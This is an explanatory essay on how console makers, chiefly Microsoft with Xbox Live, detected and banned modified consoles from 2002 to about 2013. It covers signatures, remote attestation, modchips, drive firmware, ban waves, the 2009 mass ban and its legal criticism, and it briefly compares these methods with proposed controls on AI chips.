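# Banning modified game consoles from online services, and the parallel with AI chips

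## Why console makers ban devices they cannot block

A console ban blocks one console from its maker's online services, whoever signs in on it, whereas an account ban blocks one user account on any console. Makers aim console bans mostly at modified consoles, whose owners have changed the hardware, the firmware (the software built into a component) or the game disc or cartridge to run software the maker did not approve. Microsoft issued its first bans on the Xbox Live network in 2002. In November 2009 it banned more than 600,000 consoles at once, according to a BBC figure cited in Infopackets' *Microsoft Bans Thousands of Pirated Xbox 360s from Xbox Live*. Nintendo has banned Switch 2 consoles since 2025.

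After a sale, the owner can open the console, solder wires to it and study it for years. The maker can do little about that, but it still runs the servers for online play, updates and the shop, and it decides which consoles can connect to them. Some proposals would control AI chips in the same way, by requiring them to prove their identity and state before they get cloud access or a licence to run.

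### Signatures, certificates and attestation

A modern console runs only software that its maker has signed, largely for commercial reasons. Microsoft subsidised the first Xbox and earned the money back on games, so it lost money when a buyer turned the machine into a cheap Linux computer or played copied discs on it. Early consoles had no such lock. Prado's *Breaking the console* recounts that the Atari 2600 of 1977 would run the program on any memory chip wired to the right connector. Atari could only sue unwelcome publishers.

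To sign a program, the maker computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if a single byte of the program changes. It then processes the hash with a private key, a secret number that stays inside the company, to produce the signature. The console holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. Before a program starts, the console computes the hash again and uses the public key to check it against the signature. The check fails if the program has been altered or comes from anyone without the private key.

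Attackers could also target the software that performs this check, so consoles verify it in stages. A small program in read-only memory checks the next program before starting it, that program checks the one after it, and so on up to the game. Copetti's technical study of the Xbox 360 describes the last stage, in which a supervising program called the hypervisor checks each piece of software for Microsoft's signature before marking the memory that holds it as executable.

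A server can also use signatures to check that a device is genuine. In the factory, the maker puts a private key into each device and signs a statement, called the device certificate, that the matching public key belongs to a genuine unit. When the device later connects, the server sends it a random number. The device signs the number with its private key, which never has to leave the device, and the server checks the signature against the certificate.

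Remote attestation extends the idea from a device's identity to the software it runs. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, gives the standard account. The device produces signed evidence about its state, and a verifier, usually a server, compares this evidence with known good values. The service the device is connecting to receives the result and applies its own rules to grant full access, reduced access or none.

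A device's evidence about its software is worthless if that software can write its own report. Code in read-only memory therefore takes a fingerprint of the boot loader before starting it, the boot loader does the same for the operating system's kernel, and no layer may alter the record of itself. The device must also sign the evidence together with a fresh random number from the verifier, so an owner cannot save a clean report and replay it later. AI chips that support attestation follow the same basic process.

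Activision uses the procedure on PCs for its *Call of Duty* shooting games. It relies on two common features, described in Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025). A security chip called a TPM verifies that nobody has tampered with the start-up process, and Secure Boot lets a PC load only trusted software when Windows starts. Cheaters can manipulate checks run on the PC itself to report that everything is "all clear", according to Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026), so the company now has Microsoft's servers verify that both features are on. Players whose PCs fail the check can still play, but only in one casual mode of each of two games and never against console players.

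Some honest players also fail attestation, because certain versions of AMD's TPM software return an error until the player installs new firmware. The procedure has had security flaws too. When claims spread in 2026 that players could bypass it, Activision said Microsoft had already fixed the vulnerability, according to a secondhand report in Techopedia.

### Four kinds of modification

A modchip is a small chip that an owner solders onto the console's circuit board to defeat a security check. Sony's first PlayStation checked for a special signal near the inner edge of each disc, which ordinary CD writers could not reproduce. The modchip supplied that signal, so the console accepted copies. Later modchips attack the start-up process. For the Xbox 360, hackers found in 2011 that a pulse of 4 to 60 billionths of a second on the processor's reset line disrupts the processor without restarting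 it. Their chip slows the processor and sends the pulse while the processor is comparing the hash of the next program. If the timing is right, the comparison gives a match and altered code runs. If not, the console restarts and the chip repeats the attack.

Altering the disc drive's firmware does not modify the main processor. On the Xbox 360, only the drive checks whether a disc is genuine, and the hypervisor relies on the result, as Copetti explains. Genuine discs contain deliberately faulty sectors that the drive has to find and that ordinary burners do not copy. In May 2006 a hacker called commodore4eva released replacement firmware that made one make of drive look for the security data in a place where a pirated disc could hold it. Owners had to open the console and connect the drive to a PC to install it. The firmware was useful for little besides piracy, because the game on the copied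 disc still needed Microsoft's signature.

Custom system software, such as freeBOOT, a version of the official Xbox 360 operating system without the signature check, removes that last restriction too. Installing such software requires a way around the console's protections, such as a modchip or a mistake in software that the maker has signed. On Nintendo's Wii, owners could use a saved game that gave the hero's horse in a *Zelda* title an overlong name, which overflowed the memory set aside for it and let their own code run. The game's valid signature showed who had published it, but not whether it handled its input safely.

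A flash cartridge imitates a genuine game card and loads games from a memory card. The owner plugs it in without changing anything inside the console, so an inspection of the console's hardware and system software would find both in their factory state. Any evidence has to come from the game or from the way the cartridge behaves.

### Flaws in hardware already sold

Console makers can fix many flaws with a software update. Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in the Xbox 360's hypervisor in January 2007, a month before an anonymous hacker published it. To keep owners from going back to the older version, Microsoft's updates burn fuses inside the processor, and the console will not start if the number of burnt fuses does not match the installed updates. Hackers got around this by timing how long the console took to check a secret code. A correct byte took 0.22 milliseconds and a wrong one 0.21,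 so they could guess the code byte by byte and reinstall the old software. Microsoft blocked this method in early 2008.

Manufacturers cannot update code that is permanently written into a chip. In 2018 the researcher Kate Temkin and the ReSwitched team disclosed a flaw in such code in the Nintendo Switch. Sending an oversized USB message to a console in recovery mode overwrote part of its memory and ran the sender's code before any signature check. The faulty code was in read-only memory, and Prado notes that Nintendo could correct it only in later versions of the chip, which left millions of consoles permanently vulnerable. The Xbox 360's reset flaw was in the processor's circuitry, and Microsoft spent about three years on updates that made the attack harder before blocking it in new consoles with a new circuit board.

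The PlayStation 3's signing method required a new random number for every signature, but Sony used the same number each time, which allowed anyone with two signatures to calculate the company's private key. After a hacker published the key, outsiders could sign software that existing consoles accepted as Sony's own, and Sony could not easily replace the key in consoles it had already sold.

Console makers can quickly change the rules on their servers, which owners cannot physically modify as they can a console. Xbox Live admitted only consoles with the latest system software, which pushed owners to install fixes, and it kept a blacklist of modified consoles. Prado treats loss of online service as a complement to technical locks, and argues that for people who value online play, this loss outweighs any benefit of running unsigned code. His argument is plausible for that group but does not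 apply to owners who never go online.

### The four steps of a ban

To ban a console, the maker has to recognise the device, gather evidence that someone has modified it, decide whom to ban and when, and then refuse service.

A server cannot rely on the owner's account to recognize a banned console, because the owner can open another one. The console needs a device identity, which is secret data that lets the server tell it from every other console. A certificate that proves only that a console is genuine would not be enough. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that may want to admit only the office laptops it owns, which requires a key or other data specific to each machine.

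A banned owner can evade the ban by obtaining another console's secrets and presenting that console's identity to the server. Each Xbox 360 processor carries its own key, set in fuses at the factory, which encrypts the other keys stored in the console. No user can read this key on an intact console, but an owner who runs Linux with full control of the hardware can display it on the screen and then obtain the other secrets. PC players can evade bans more easily, by randomising the hardware details that a game company uses to recognise a computer or by stealing someone else's account.

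Evidence for a ban may come from the console or from activity recorded on the servers. In *A Guest Post from Stepto Regarding Console Suspensions*, Toulouse, then head of enforcement for Xbox Live, wrote that his team banned consoles for reasons including cheating, fraud, unauthorised software and illegitimate copies of games. He said that in most cases staff reviewed a lot of data before acting, and that they very rarely used software features on the Xbox itself to help. However, the console's system software did include routines that reported back to Microsoft.

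Owners can hide this evidence by installing custom system software that falsifies the report, or by altering the drive's firmware so that unmodified system software relays false information from the drive. Remote attestation helps against custom system software if the owner has no access to the measuring code or the signing key. It helps against altered drive firmware only if the drive also produces evidence. Birkholz and colleagues therefore hold that a device made of several parts should be trusted only after every part has been checked.

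A console maker can miss a modified console, or it can ban one whose owner broke no rules. Toulouse admitted to a batch of false bans between August 29 and September 9 of one year, which he said affected "a handful" of consoles. He blamed a software fault rather than his team's normal review, reversed the bans, stopped using the software, and gave the owners three months of paid membership and 1,600 points to spend in the shop. Microsoft could tell exactly which consoles were affected, so no owner had to prove their innocence.

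Theft can also cause mistaken bans. Riot Games banned more than 3.6 million accounts for cheating in the first four years of its shooting game *Valorant*, and later reversed 4% of its cheating bans because the accounts had been hijacked, according to Chavez in *Vanguard x VALORANT*. If that rate held throughout, Riot reversed about 144,000 bans. The rate does not apply to console bans, because a console is harder to steal than a password.

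Refusing service is technically the easiest step, but it fails when the owner does not need the service. Someone who plays copied games alone, from discs, loses little from a ban. The 2009 bans hurt some owners. Infopackets, citing *PC World*, reported a flood of banned consoles for sale on Craigslist, some with hundreds of games. But a banned console could still appeal to a buyer who had no interest in Xbox Live. Refusal can also be partial or temporary. Activision first warned players who used devices that automate their controller input, partly because ordinary shops sell these devices and some buyers assume the game allows them. It then banned players temporarily, and by its own count nearly two-thirds of them came back without the device.

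### Why bans come late and in waves

Companies often wait after they detect a violation and then issue many bans together, in a ban wave. Chavez, a data engineer on Riot Games' anti-cheat team, writes that the company can often spot a cheater at once but holds back the ban, because instant bans would let cheat developers run experiments. A developer could change one part of a cheat, open a new account, see whether a ban followed, and repeat this until they worked out the detection method. A delay makes each trial longer and its result harder to interpret. Riot's *dev vanguard x lol* adds that server-side detection, followed by late and seemingly arbitrary bans, keeps the method hidden. Cheaters in Riot's *League of Legends* once played more than 45 matches before a ban. According to *dev vanguard x lol retrospective*, that figure has fallen below 10, and most of the remaining delay is deliberate.

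Delaying bans also catches more people. According to the fan-written Counter-Strike Wiki, Valve's anti-cheat system at first banned cheaters almost instantly, but its second version waited roughly three to four weeks. The delay was meant to let a new cheat spread so that Valve could identify as many people using it as possible before bans scared others off.

Some ban waves result from ordinary delays rather than strategy. The team behind the online game Realm of the Mad God banned 81 main accounts in four waves. *Recent Ban Waves & Anti-Cheating Update* attributes the slowness to internal dependencies that had blocked parts of the enforcement process. An outsider cannot tell from a wave's timing alone whether it was strategic.

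Microsoft's stated reasons for banning modified consoles don't explain when it bans them. It told owners that modifying an Xbox 360 broke the terms of use, voided the warranty and would lead to a ban, according to a statement reproduced in TechRadar's *Microsoft bans modified Xbox users from playing*. Game Developer reported that Larry Hryb, Xbox Live's programming director, said one wave of bans served the "health of the video game business". Riot's argument therefore applies to consoles only by analogy, and imperfectly. Sellers of altered firmware also want to learn what the servers detect, but each failed test gets a console banned instead of a free account, so they would learn slowly even if bans were instant. Valve's motive applies better, because a modification that seems safe for a month attracts more users, and a wave catches them together.

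While a ban is delayed, honest players keep losing to cheaters. Riot was working on a way to give them back the ranking points they had lost. A console's owner can also sell it between detection and the ban, leaving the buyer with a machine that is banned from online services.

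## 2002 to 2009: from the first Xbox Live bans to the mass ban

Microsoft began banning modified consoles within days of opening Xbox Live in November 2002. It had earlier pledged not to use the service against modchips, according to a News.com report summarised in *Xbox Live to target hackers?* (2002). Microsoft reversed that pledge in the 14-page user agreement included in the first test kits, which allowed only unmodified consoles onto the service. SPOnG's *Microsoft backtrack sees Xbox Live hunt for chipped consoles* quotes a clause that let Microsoft "retrieve information from the Xbox" to enforce the rule. By November 19, readers of Techdirt's *Microsoft Banning Modded Xboxes From Online Gaming* (2002) were arguing about the bans. One argued that buyers should be free to modify a console they had paid for, and that Microsoft was equally free to keep them off its service.

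### Modchips on the first Xbox

The earliest account of how the bans worked comes from a member of a modding forum who rang Microsoft's support line about connection trouble and admitted that he had a modchip. The support worker told him that Microsoft detected such chips when a console connected, read the console's unique ID and put it on a list of banned machines. The worker said that removing the chip afterwards would not help, because Microsoft no longer trusted the machine. Neowin's *MS accused of banning mod chip Xbox from Live service* relayed the story but cautioned that people without modchips had connection trouble too. This account is weak evidence, but later reports from banned owners agree with most of it.

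Microsoft's early checks examined the BIOS, the basic software that starts the machine. A modchip usually made the first Xbox start from an altered BIOS, and Becker (2004), in *Is Microsoft using 'Halo 2' to thwart Xbox hackers?*, writes that the service checked whether a console was running Microsoft's original. Owners avoided detection by using a switch to turn the chip off before they signed in, so the console started from Microsoft's own BIOS and passed the check.

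Owners who could switch their chips off were banned mostly through carelessness. One of them explains in the forum thread *Banned Xbox Live* (2004) that he forgot to turn his chip off. He had thought the console would connect only if he opened the Live menus, but some games signed players in automatically.

Just before the shooting game *Halo 2* went on sale on November 9, 2004, Microsoft updated Xbox Live, and hundreds of owners reported in forums that they could no longer connect. Edwards (2004) wrote in *Modded XBOX's Not Allowed on Live* that the update blocked even consoles whose chips could be switched off. Cameron Ferroni, who ran the Xbox software platform, confirmed the crackdown but would not explain how Microsoft checked the machines, according to CBS News' *Microsoft's Xbox Crackdown*.

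Most of the banned owners who described their cases blamed the hard drive. The Xbox came with a drive of 8 or 10 gigabytes, and many modders had put in a much bigger one to hold games, music and films. Becker thought the service now rejected any console with a non-standard drive. But some owners with large drives stayed online. In a forum thread started by the user budz, a man with a 250-gigabyte drive reported no trouble and said he had first joined Xbox Live with that drive already installed. He concluded that Microsoft recorded which drive a console had when it first signed in, and later banned consoles whose drive had changed. A systems administrator whom Becker interviewed had the same theory and thought Microsoft compared serial numbers.

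The theory explains both the bans and the exceptions. If it is right, the 2004 check was similar to a crude form of attestation, since Microsoft compared a console's current state with a record of its earlier one. But another post in the thread mentions bans on consoles that had their original drives and only software modifications, so Microsoft probably checked more than the drive.

According to the same thread, Microsoft banned the console by the identity stored in a small memory chip on its circuit board, and the player's account still worked on another Xbox. As early as November 2002, hobbyists claimed that a banned console could return under a changed identity. CentrumXP's *Jak ponownie "zalegalizować" przerabianą konsolę Xbox* (2002), a Polish report on the trick, doubted that it would work for long, because Microsoft had said it might toughen the penalty.

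The bans reached few owners. In 2004 about 1 million of the 15.5 million people with an Xbox used Xbox Live, and Ferroni said that Microsoft had no way to check the consoles of people who stayed offline. Carless and Jenkins (2004) point out in *Microsoft Cracks Down On Xbox Mod Chip Users* that Microsoft could not count them either. GamesBeat's *Microsoft boots lots of Xbox 360 "modders" from Xbox Live* later estimated that the bans removed "maybe 1 percent" of the first Xbox's online community. At the 2004 membership, that would be about 10,000 users. Microsoft concentrated on people who mass-produced modifications or pirated games, and did not sue individual owners. David Rocci, an American who openly sold modchips, received a five-month jail sentence.

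### Copied discs on the Xbox 360

A BIOS check could not detect altered drive firmware, the first common modification of the Xbox 360. According to Gear Live's *Xbox 360 Hack* (2006), Microsoft said in May 2006 that nobody had broken the console's core security, but conceded that an attacker could interfere with the authentication between the drive and the console on some machines. Because the rest of the console was intact, evidence of the modification had to come from the drive, the disc or records of what the owner had played.

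Hobbyists disagreed about whether Microsoft could detect an altered drive. arcon5's *Microsoft Banning 360 Firmware Modders?* (2006), a discussion on the technology site Slashdot, began with an article arguing that detection would be easy. According to the article, Microsoft wrote the console's system software and decided what went on the discs, so it could change how the two worked together and catch any drive that still gave the old responses. One reader replied that the hackers controlled the drive completely and could program it to give any new response, while Microsoft could not change the discs it had already sold. He added that the newest altered firmware could not be read out for inspection.

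Both arguments were partly right. Microsoft could add a new test in any update without announcing it. The hackers could then work out the test and write firmware that passed it, but until they did, anyone who connected with the old firmware risked a ban. Marc Whitten, the general manager of Xbox Live, later called banning "a cat and mouse game", as Engadget's *Whitten: Xbox Live banning 'a cat and mouse game'* (2009) reported.

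The same discussion contains an early dispute over evidence from play records. A player had complained of a ban and said his console was unmodified. One reader looked up his public profile and found it suspicious. The player had 77,103 achievement points, although the reader counted only about 66,000 available from the 66 games then on sale, and he was playing *Cars* a day before its release. Other readers said that games bought abroad could raise the total and that somebody had seen *Cars* in a shop the previous weekend. Microsoft had much fuller records than an outsider, but early play would remain a doubtful sign of piracy as long as shops sold games before the official date.

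Microsoft confirmed bans of modified Xbox 360s in May 2007, after a system update. BetaNews' *Modded 360s Banned from Xbox Live* (2007) reported that Microsoft could now test for both altered firmware and a copied disc in the drive. The Escapist's *Microsoft Banning Modified Xbox 360 Consoles From Live* suggested that the update checked the disc rather than looking for particular changes in the firmware. Hackers had added features to their firmware to make copies harder to spot, but these did not seem to help. Forum posts cited in CDRinfo's *Microsoft Bans Modified Xbox 360 Consoles From Xbox LIVE* (2007) said that the ban affected both makes of drive and every version of the altered firmware. None of these technical details came from Microsoft, which said only that it had detected modifications. Banned owners got an error code when they tried to connect, but could still use their accounts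 on other consoles.

Microsoft said it wanted a level playing field. This reason made sense for the first Xbox, where a modchip let owners run software that cheated, but less sense for the altered drive. As a reader pointed out on Slashdot (2007), the signature check meant that a copy had to be identical to the original to run, so the modification did not help anybody cheat. Piracy explains the timing better. Buyers of the game *Crackdown* received access to a test version of *Halo 3*, and people were copying the disc to get into the test. Microsoft mentioned the test in its announcement as a reason the issue had become more important.

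The announcement drew hundreds of replies, most of them approving. According to techpartner.news' *Microsoft bans modded Xbox 360s from Live*, several people claimed that Microsoft had banned their unmodified consoles. Others predicted that banned machines would be sold on eBay in large numbers, or that owners would overheat them to get a replacement under warranty.

The next large wave of bans came in November 2008, around the release of *Gears of War 2*. Computerwoche's *Microsoft responds to Xbox Live bannings* described reports of unusually many bans and suspicions that Microsoft was mistakenly banning people who had merely got the game early. Microsoft said it had acted against "a small percentage" of consoles; Xbox Live then had 14 million members. According to The Register's *Microsoft boots modders off Xbox Live*, Microsoft threatened owners of modified consoles with permanent loss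 of access on November 13, 2008, when it was already banning such consoles.

Nobody outside Microsoft had worked out how the company found the modified consoles. Some owners told TechRadar that they had started a copied game only with the network cable unplugged and had still been blocked. If they were right, the console stored evidence and sent it to Microsoft the next time it connected.

### The ban of November 2009

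By late 2009, a ban could affect far more console owners than in 2004. Xbox Live had more than 20 million members, and over two-thirds of Xbox 360 owners used it, according to GamesBeat's *Microsoft's Xbox Live chief on banning modders and browsing Facebook photos on TV*. The year's biggest game, *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, came out on November 10 and made $310 million in North America and Britain on its first day, by its publisher's estimate. That week, 2 million people were logged in to Xbox Live at once, a milestone for the service.

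On November 4, six days before the release, Larry Hryb of Xbox Live wrote on his blog that Microsoft was banning consoles modified to play pirated games. *Banned Xbox 360 Consoles Find Home on eBay, Craigslist* (Eddy, 2009) gives the date of the post. A week later, Microsoft confirmed to The Register that it had removed "a small percentage" of its members. Newspapers reported the story, and MCV, a trade magazine, wrote that Microsoft had cut the consoles off "yesterday".

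The bans probably took longer than a day. A seller quoted in AFP's *Xbox Live boots pirate videogame players* (2009), a news agency report of November 12, said he "got banned last week", which would be before the game came out. Kotaku also placed the bans before the release, and added that Microsoft had taken similar action when *Halo 3: ODST* came out that autumn. The Register could not establish whether the cut-offs had all come within a few days or over the service's seven years. The "mass ban" was therefore most likely the peak of a campaign that had been running for some time. Microsoft may not have saved every ban for a wave, since one owner wrote in the comments on Hackaday's *Banned Xbox 360s boon or bust* (2009) that he bought a replacement console, altered its drive and lost access again within 24 hours.

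In its public statement, Microsoft repeated its warning about modified consoles and promised not to act against members who followed the rules, had bought a retail copy of *Modern Warfare 2* and played it on an unmodified console. AFP thought people playing the game online before its release had partly triggered the crackdown. Early play was suspicious because pirated copies were already circulating, but the promise implied that Microsoft would not ban anyone for early play alone.

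CDRinfo's *Microsoft Bans Xbox Live Users* reproduces the message that banned owners saw on the screen. It said that the console had been banned for violating the terms of use, that Microsoft did not give details about console bans, and that there was "no recourse". Other console makers were less strict at the time. The Register knew of no case in which Sony had removed a modified PlayStation 3 from its network.

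### What a banned console lost

A banned Xbox 360 could still play games offline, but it could no longer connect to Xbox Live for online matches or Netflix films. Players kept their accounts, and Martin (2009) explained in *Microsoft will not apologise for Xbox bans* that they could recover their profiles on a new Xbox 360. Chris Lewis, a Microsoft vice-president in Europe, seemed to contradict this when he told Sky News that "we lock that account down", in remarks reported by The Escapist. Given the other descriptions of the ban, he was probably speaking loosely.

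Owners also reported losing features and data that did not depend on Microsoft's servers. According to unnamed sources in Digital Trends' *Potential Fix for Banned Xbox 360s*, a banned console could no longer install games on its hard disk or act as a media extender, which plays music and films from a PC in the same house. The sources said the ban also corrupted saved games and profiles stored on the machine. A banned player quoted by E-Commerce Times complained that he could no longer stream media from his PC, and another, a Hackaday reader, reported being unable to install *Modern Warfare 2*.

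Microsoft's public statements mentioned only a ban from Xbox Live, and Digital Trends' *Microsoft Barring Modded Consoles from Xbox Live* said that banned consoles worked normally when they were not using the service. But the reports of lost functions are specific and come from several places. A Hackaday reader's explanation fits them. He said that Microsoft kept the list of bans on its servers, but that a banned console lost its hard-disk functions when its owner next signed in.

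Losing installation had only a modest effect in practice, because an installed game still needed its disc in the drive. But it would mean that Microsoft had not only refused to serve the console but also used the connection to switch off features of a machine that somebody else owned. The distinction the Techdirt reader drew in 2002, between the buyer's box and Microsoft's service, would then no longer describe what a ban did.

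The simplest way for owners to get online play back was to buy another console. Another Hackaday reader used XLink Kai, a program that carries a console's local network traffic over the internet, so owners of banned consoles could play one another without connecting to Microsoft's servers. Others were already copying the identity of an unbanned console, a method that spread in the following years.

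### The number of banned consoles

Microsoft never published a figure for the mass ban, and the press estimates have little evidence behind them. The higher estimate, 1 million, came from the magazine InformationWeek, according to Kotaku. The lower, 600,000, was circulating online when The Register reported it. The Register found it reasonable because Microsoft had spoken of a small percentage, and 600,000 was 3% of Xbox Live's 20 million members. That is a weak test, since a company could also call 1% (200,000) or 5% (1 million) small. The BBC figure of more than 600,000 that Infopackets cited may well come from the same online rumour.

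Whitten said "It wasn't a million people" and told reporters to check the million figure because it came from one news source (Alexander, 2009, *Amid Class Action Suit Reports, Microsoft Defends Xbox Live Modded Console Bans*). He did not say how far off it was. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also noted that Microsoft had rejected the figure, but inferred from the number of banned consoles for sale that the true figure was still large. GamesBeat thought the whole range from 600,000 to a million sounded "pretty high".

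Abington IP, a law firm that wanted to sue Microsoft over the bans, gave a lower estimate of "tens of thousands" of owners, even though it had an incentive to make the group sound big. Eddy found hundreds of consoles for sale in the Craigslist sections for New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, which is consistent with either 50,000 or 600,000 bans.

The percentages are also flawed because they compare banned consoles with Xbox Live's 20 million members. Members of a family often share one console, so 600,000 consoles would probably be more than 3% of those that connected. The only certainties are that many banned consoles were listed in classified ads and that Microsoft said it had banned fewer than a million.

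### How Microsoft found the modified consoles

Microsoft said much more about its right to look for modifications than about how it detected them. The terms of service, which EFF quotes, allowed it to send data or applications to any device on Xbox Live "for the express purpose of detecting an unauthorized modification". Its published reasons for banning a console were tampering with the hardware to play illegitimate software, online fraud and repeated serious misconduct by the console's accounts. CDRinfo reported that Microsoft said many factors led to a suspension but gave no details of how it recognised a modified machine.

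A spokesperson told Kotaku that Microsoft had acted against consoles that "have been modified and were used to play pirated game discs". This suggests that the company had evidence of copying as well as of an altered drive, or at least that it wanted both before it banned anyone.

Hobbyists inferred the rest, and their most detailed theory concerned timing. A Hackaday reader said that altered firmware took microseconds longer than the original to answer the console, and that Microsoft had learned to measure the delay. He said he had been banned with a genuine disc in the drive, which would suggest that the drive triggered the ban, not the disc. He also believed that the console saved the response times in its memory and uploaded them later, although he asked others to correct him if he was wrong. Stored measurements would explain why owners in 2008 were caught after playing copies offline.

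Another reader, who had checked all his copies carefully after an earlier ban, was caught again and suspected either a mistake of his own or a new test. Digital Trends' sources also said that the ban worked by detecting altered firmware. The hacker commodore4eva, who had released the first such firmware in 2006, evidently believed this, because he put his other projects aside to write a version as close as possible to the factory original. He was well informed but had no special access to Microsoft's servers, so his decision shows only what he thought Microsoft was checking.

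Game Informer was probably wrong to tell readers that a hard drive from another manufacturer would also get a console banned. That had apparently been true of the first Xbox in 2004, but Microsoft did not list storage among its reasons for banning an Xbox 360.

The secrecy also makes it impossible to know how many bans were mistaken. Digital Trends heard from people who said they had never modified their banned consoles, and from others whose modified consoles still connected. Some of the denials may have been false, but owners who were telling the truth had no way to prove it, because Microsoft would not tell them what evidence it had and did not accept appeals.

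### Banned consoles for sale

Within days, many banned consoles were for sale on eBay and Craigslist. Eddy found that most of those on Craigslist were priced at $150 to $200 with games and accessories included, while bidding on eBay started as low as $10. Slice of SciFi's *X Box Live locks out modded users* (2009) put the average price of a modified console at about $90, compared with a normal market price of around $200. On those figures, losing Xbox Live cut a console's value by more than half.

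Many of these sales were honest. Some sellers mentioned the ban at the top of the advertisement, and some recommended the console for young children or for adults who did not care about online play. A few buyers sought out banned machines. One Hackaday reader had found plenty at $60 to $80 and saw no drawback, since he played online games on his PC. Others wanted cheap hardware to run Linux on.

Someone who unknowingly bought a banned console had little protection. The ban applied to the console, so it remained after a sale, and nothing on the outside of the machine showed it. Hryb warned that a banned used console would not connect to Xbox Live and that the warranty did not transfer to a new owner. Slice of SciFi reported that Microsoft would not help or compensate people who bought one by accident. A Hackaday reader suggested checking a console by requesting a repair on Microsoft's website,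 which would refuse the request if the console was banned. A careful buyer could perhaps have used this test, but few would have known about it.

Shops could also pass on banned consoles. The owner whose replacement console lost access within a day returned it, told the shop that it did not suit his requirements, and got a refund. He did not say whether the shop resold it, but if it did, the next customer bought a console that was banned because of his modification.

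Microsoft had correctly identified these buyers' consoles as modified, so the bans were not false in the usual sense, but they penalized the buyers instead of the people who had broken the rules. An account ban would have stayed with the original owner, who could easily have evaded it.

### EFF's criticism and the proposed lawsuit

EFF objected to Microsoft's terms of service, under which the company wrote the rules, searched for violations and decided each case at its "complete and sole discretion". It said little in defence of piracy. EFF wrote that a provider with such terms often behaves as if it were "the judge, jury and executioner". Almost every online service had similar clauses, and hardly anyone had challenged them in court. EFF asked readers to imagine losing their email in the same way.

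Part of EFF's evidence does not quite fit the console bans. EFF quoted Hryb's remark that a banned player could "kiss that $50 goodbye", meaning the yearly subscription, but he was talking about account bans for bad behaviour, which could last a day, a week or forever. Someone whose console was banned kept the subscription and could use it on another Xbox 360, if they had or could afford one. EFF's criticism of Microsoft's unlimited discretion does not depend on this remark, and Microsoft's refusal to give reasons or hear appeals supports it.

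Abington IP also raised the issue of subscriptions. In mid-November it began looking for banned owners to join a class action, including anyone who had not received a refund for the unused part of a subscription. Its main complaint was the timing. In a text quoted by Silicon UK, it argued that Microsoft had "conveniently" held the bans back until people had bought *Modern Warfare 2*, *Halo 3: ODST* and their Live memberships. Earlier bans would have reduced all those sales. The firm also called the ban indiscriminate, because it affected people who had nothing to do with piracy and, as GameSpot's *Xbox Live ban class-action suit being mulled* reported, took away unrelated features such as Netflix.

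The argument about *Modern Warfare 2* depends on the bans having come after the game's release. MCV's *Xbox Live class action begins* quotes the firm as saying that they came just after it, but Hryb's announcement, Kotaku's report and the seller on Craigslist all put at least some of them before it. Owners banned in the first week of November could still decide not to buy the game. The argument is stronger for *ODST*, which had been on sale for almost two months, and for memberships already paid for.

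Microsoft does seem to have timed its bans deliberately. It had acted around *Halo 2* in 2004, the *Halo 3* test in 2007 and *Gears of War 2* in 2008. But a big release is also when the most people download pirated copies, and when a ban is most likely to persuade them to buy the game. GamesBeat thought the company was preparing for the surge of new players. The pattern fits these motives as well as the one Abington alleged, and Abington offered no internal evidence to distinguish between them.

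Microsoft replied that it was "well within its legal rights", according to The Register's *Microsoft stands tall over Xbox Live lawsuit threat* (2009). Every user had accepted terms that prohibited modification, and the company had repeated the rule publicly in November 2008 and on November 4, 2009. Whitten said that the banned users were pirating software and that Microsoft had a duty to look after its partners, the game makers.

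The type of modification supports him on the first point. An altered drive was useful only for playing copied games, and freeBOOT, which let a current Xbox 360 run homemade programs, was only just appearing when WorthPlaying (2009) reported on it on November 30. A few owners may have copied discs they had bought, to spare the originals, but they could not say they had modified the console to run Linux or a media player, as owners of the first Xbox often could. Microsoft's answer is weaker on the disabled features, because a right to refuse service does not obviously include a right to stop a console from installing games.

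Lawyers who commented on the case were sceptical. MTLR's *Microsoft Bans 'Modded' XBoxes from XBox Live*, a post on a law journal's website, calculated that refunding one $50 game per banned console would cost $30 million to $50 million, and considered such an award extremely unlikely. It also pointed out that claimants would have to admit to modifying their consoles in return for a few dollars or a coupon. A legal columnist quoted in Neowin's *Firm considers class action over Xbox Live bannings* thought the case sounded like a "cash grab".

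Abington had not filed a complaint when GameSpot reported its plans, and The Register wrote that the firm had not confirmed that it would go ahead. Press coverage of the case ended in December 2009 and mentioned no filing, ruling or settlement. The suit probably never got past the call for claimants. If so, no court decided whether Microsoft could disable a console's offline features or keep the evidence for a ban secret.

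## 2010 to 2013: copied console identities and a daily check that was withdrawn

Most of the consoles that Microsoft banned in 2009 seem to have had altered disc drives but still ran Microsoft's own system software, which could test the drive and send the results to Xbox Live. In November 2009, the month of the mass ban, a group that wanted to run Linux on the Xbox 360, called Free60, published a method of running any program on consoles with older system software. Microsoft could no longer rely on its own software running on those consoles. It had tried to fix the flaw with an update in August, but Free60 had advised owners not to install it. In 2011 the attack on the processor's reset line gave many owners of updated consoles the same control.

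Until then, Microsoft could assume that its own software produced a console's reports and that each console kept its own identity. An owner who could run any code could change both the reports and the identity.

icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*, by a security engineer who has studied the console for years, describes how Microsoft could test consoles remotely. The hypervisor could load and run small programs that Microsoft had signed. Some of them helped to install updates, and others were anti-cheat checks that Microsoft sent through Xbox Live, so it could test consoles in a new way without replacing their system software.

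The signature prevented anyone from altering the test on its way to the console, but an owner who had changed the hypervisor could still make the console return the answer an unmodified one would give. Microsoft's remaining advantage was that it could run a test owners had not prepared for, as it had with the altered drives.

### Copied identities on the Xbox 360

An Xbox 360 keeps its device identity in a file called the key vault, in a flash memory chip on the circuit board. According to a hobbyist's explanation that a reader posted under Tom's Guide's *Fix Arrives for Banned Xbox 360 Consoles*, the file holds the console's certificates, its private keys and the key that pairs it with its disc drive. Free60's *Console Security Certificate* lists the certificate's fields, which include a console ID, a part number, the date of issue, a public key and a signature. A server could use these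 to check that a console was genuine and to identify it.

But the key vault was data that an owner with enough access could replace. If a banned console contained the key vault of an unbanned one, Xbox Live treated it as the unbanned one. The hobbyist wrote that modders had known this since the first hypervisor flaw, and compared swapping the key vault to changing the identity stored in the first Xbox.

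Few people could use the method in 2009. To install a new key vault, the owner needed the banned console's own processor key, which they could normally read only by running their own code. Hackaday wrote that the owner also needed the right system software and a second, unbanned Xbox 360, and asked how many people had all of these. Anyone who did could have played on the second console instead. Copying made more sense if that console was broken, or if somebody else supplied its key vault.

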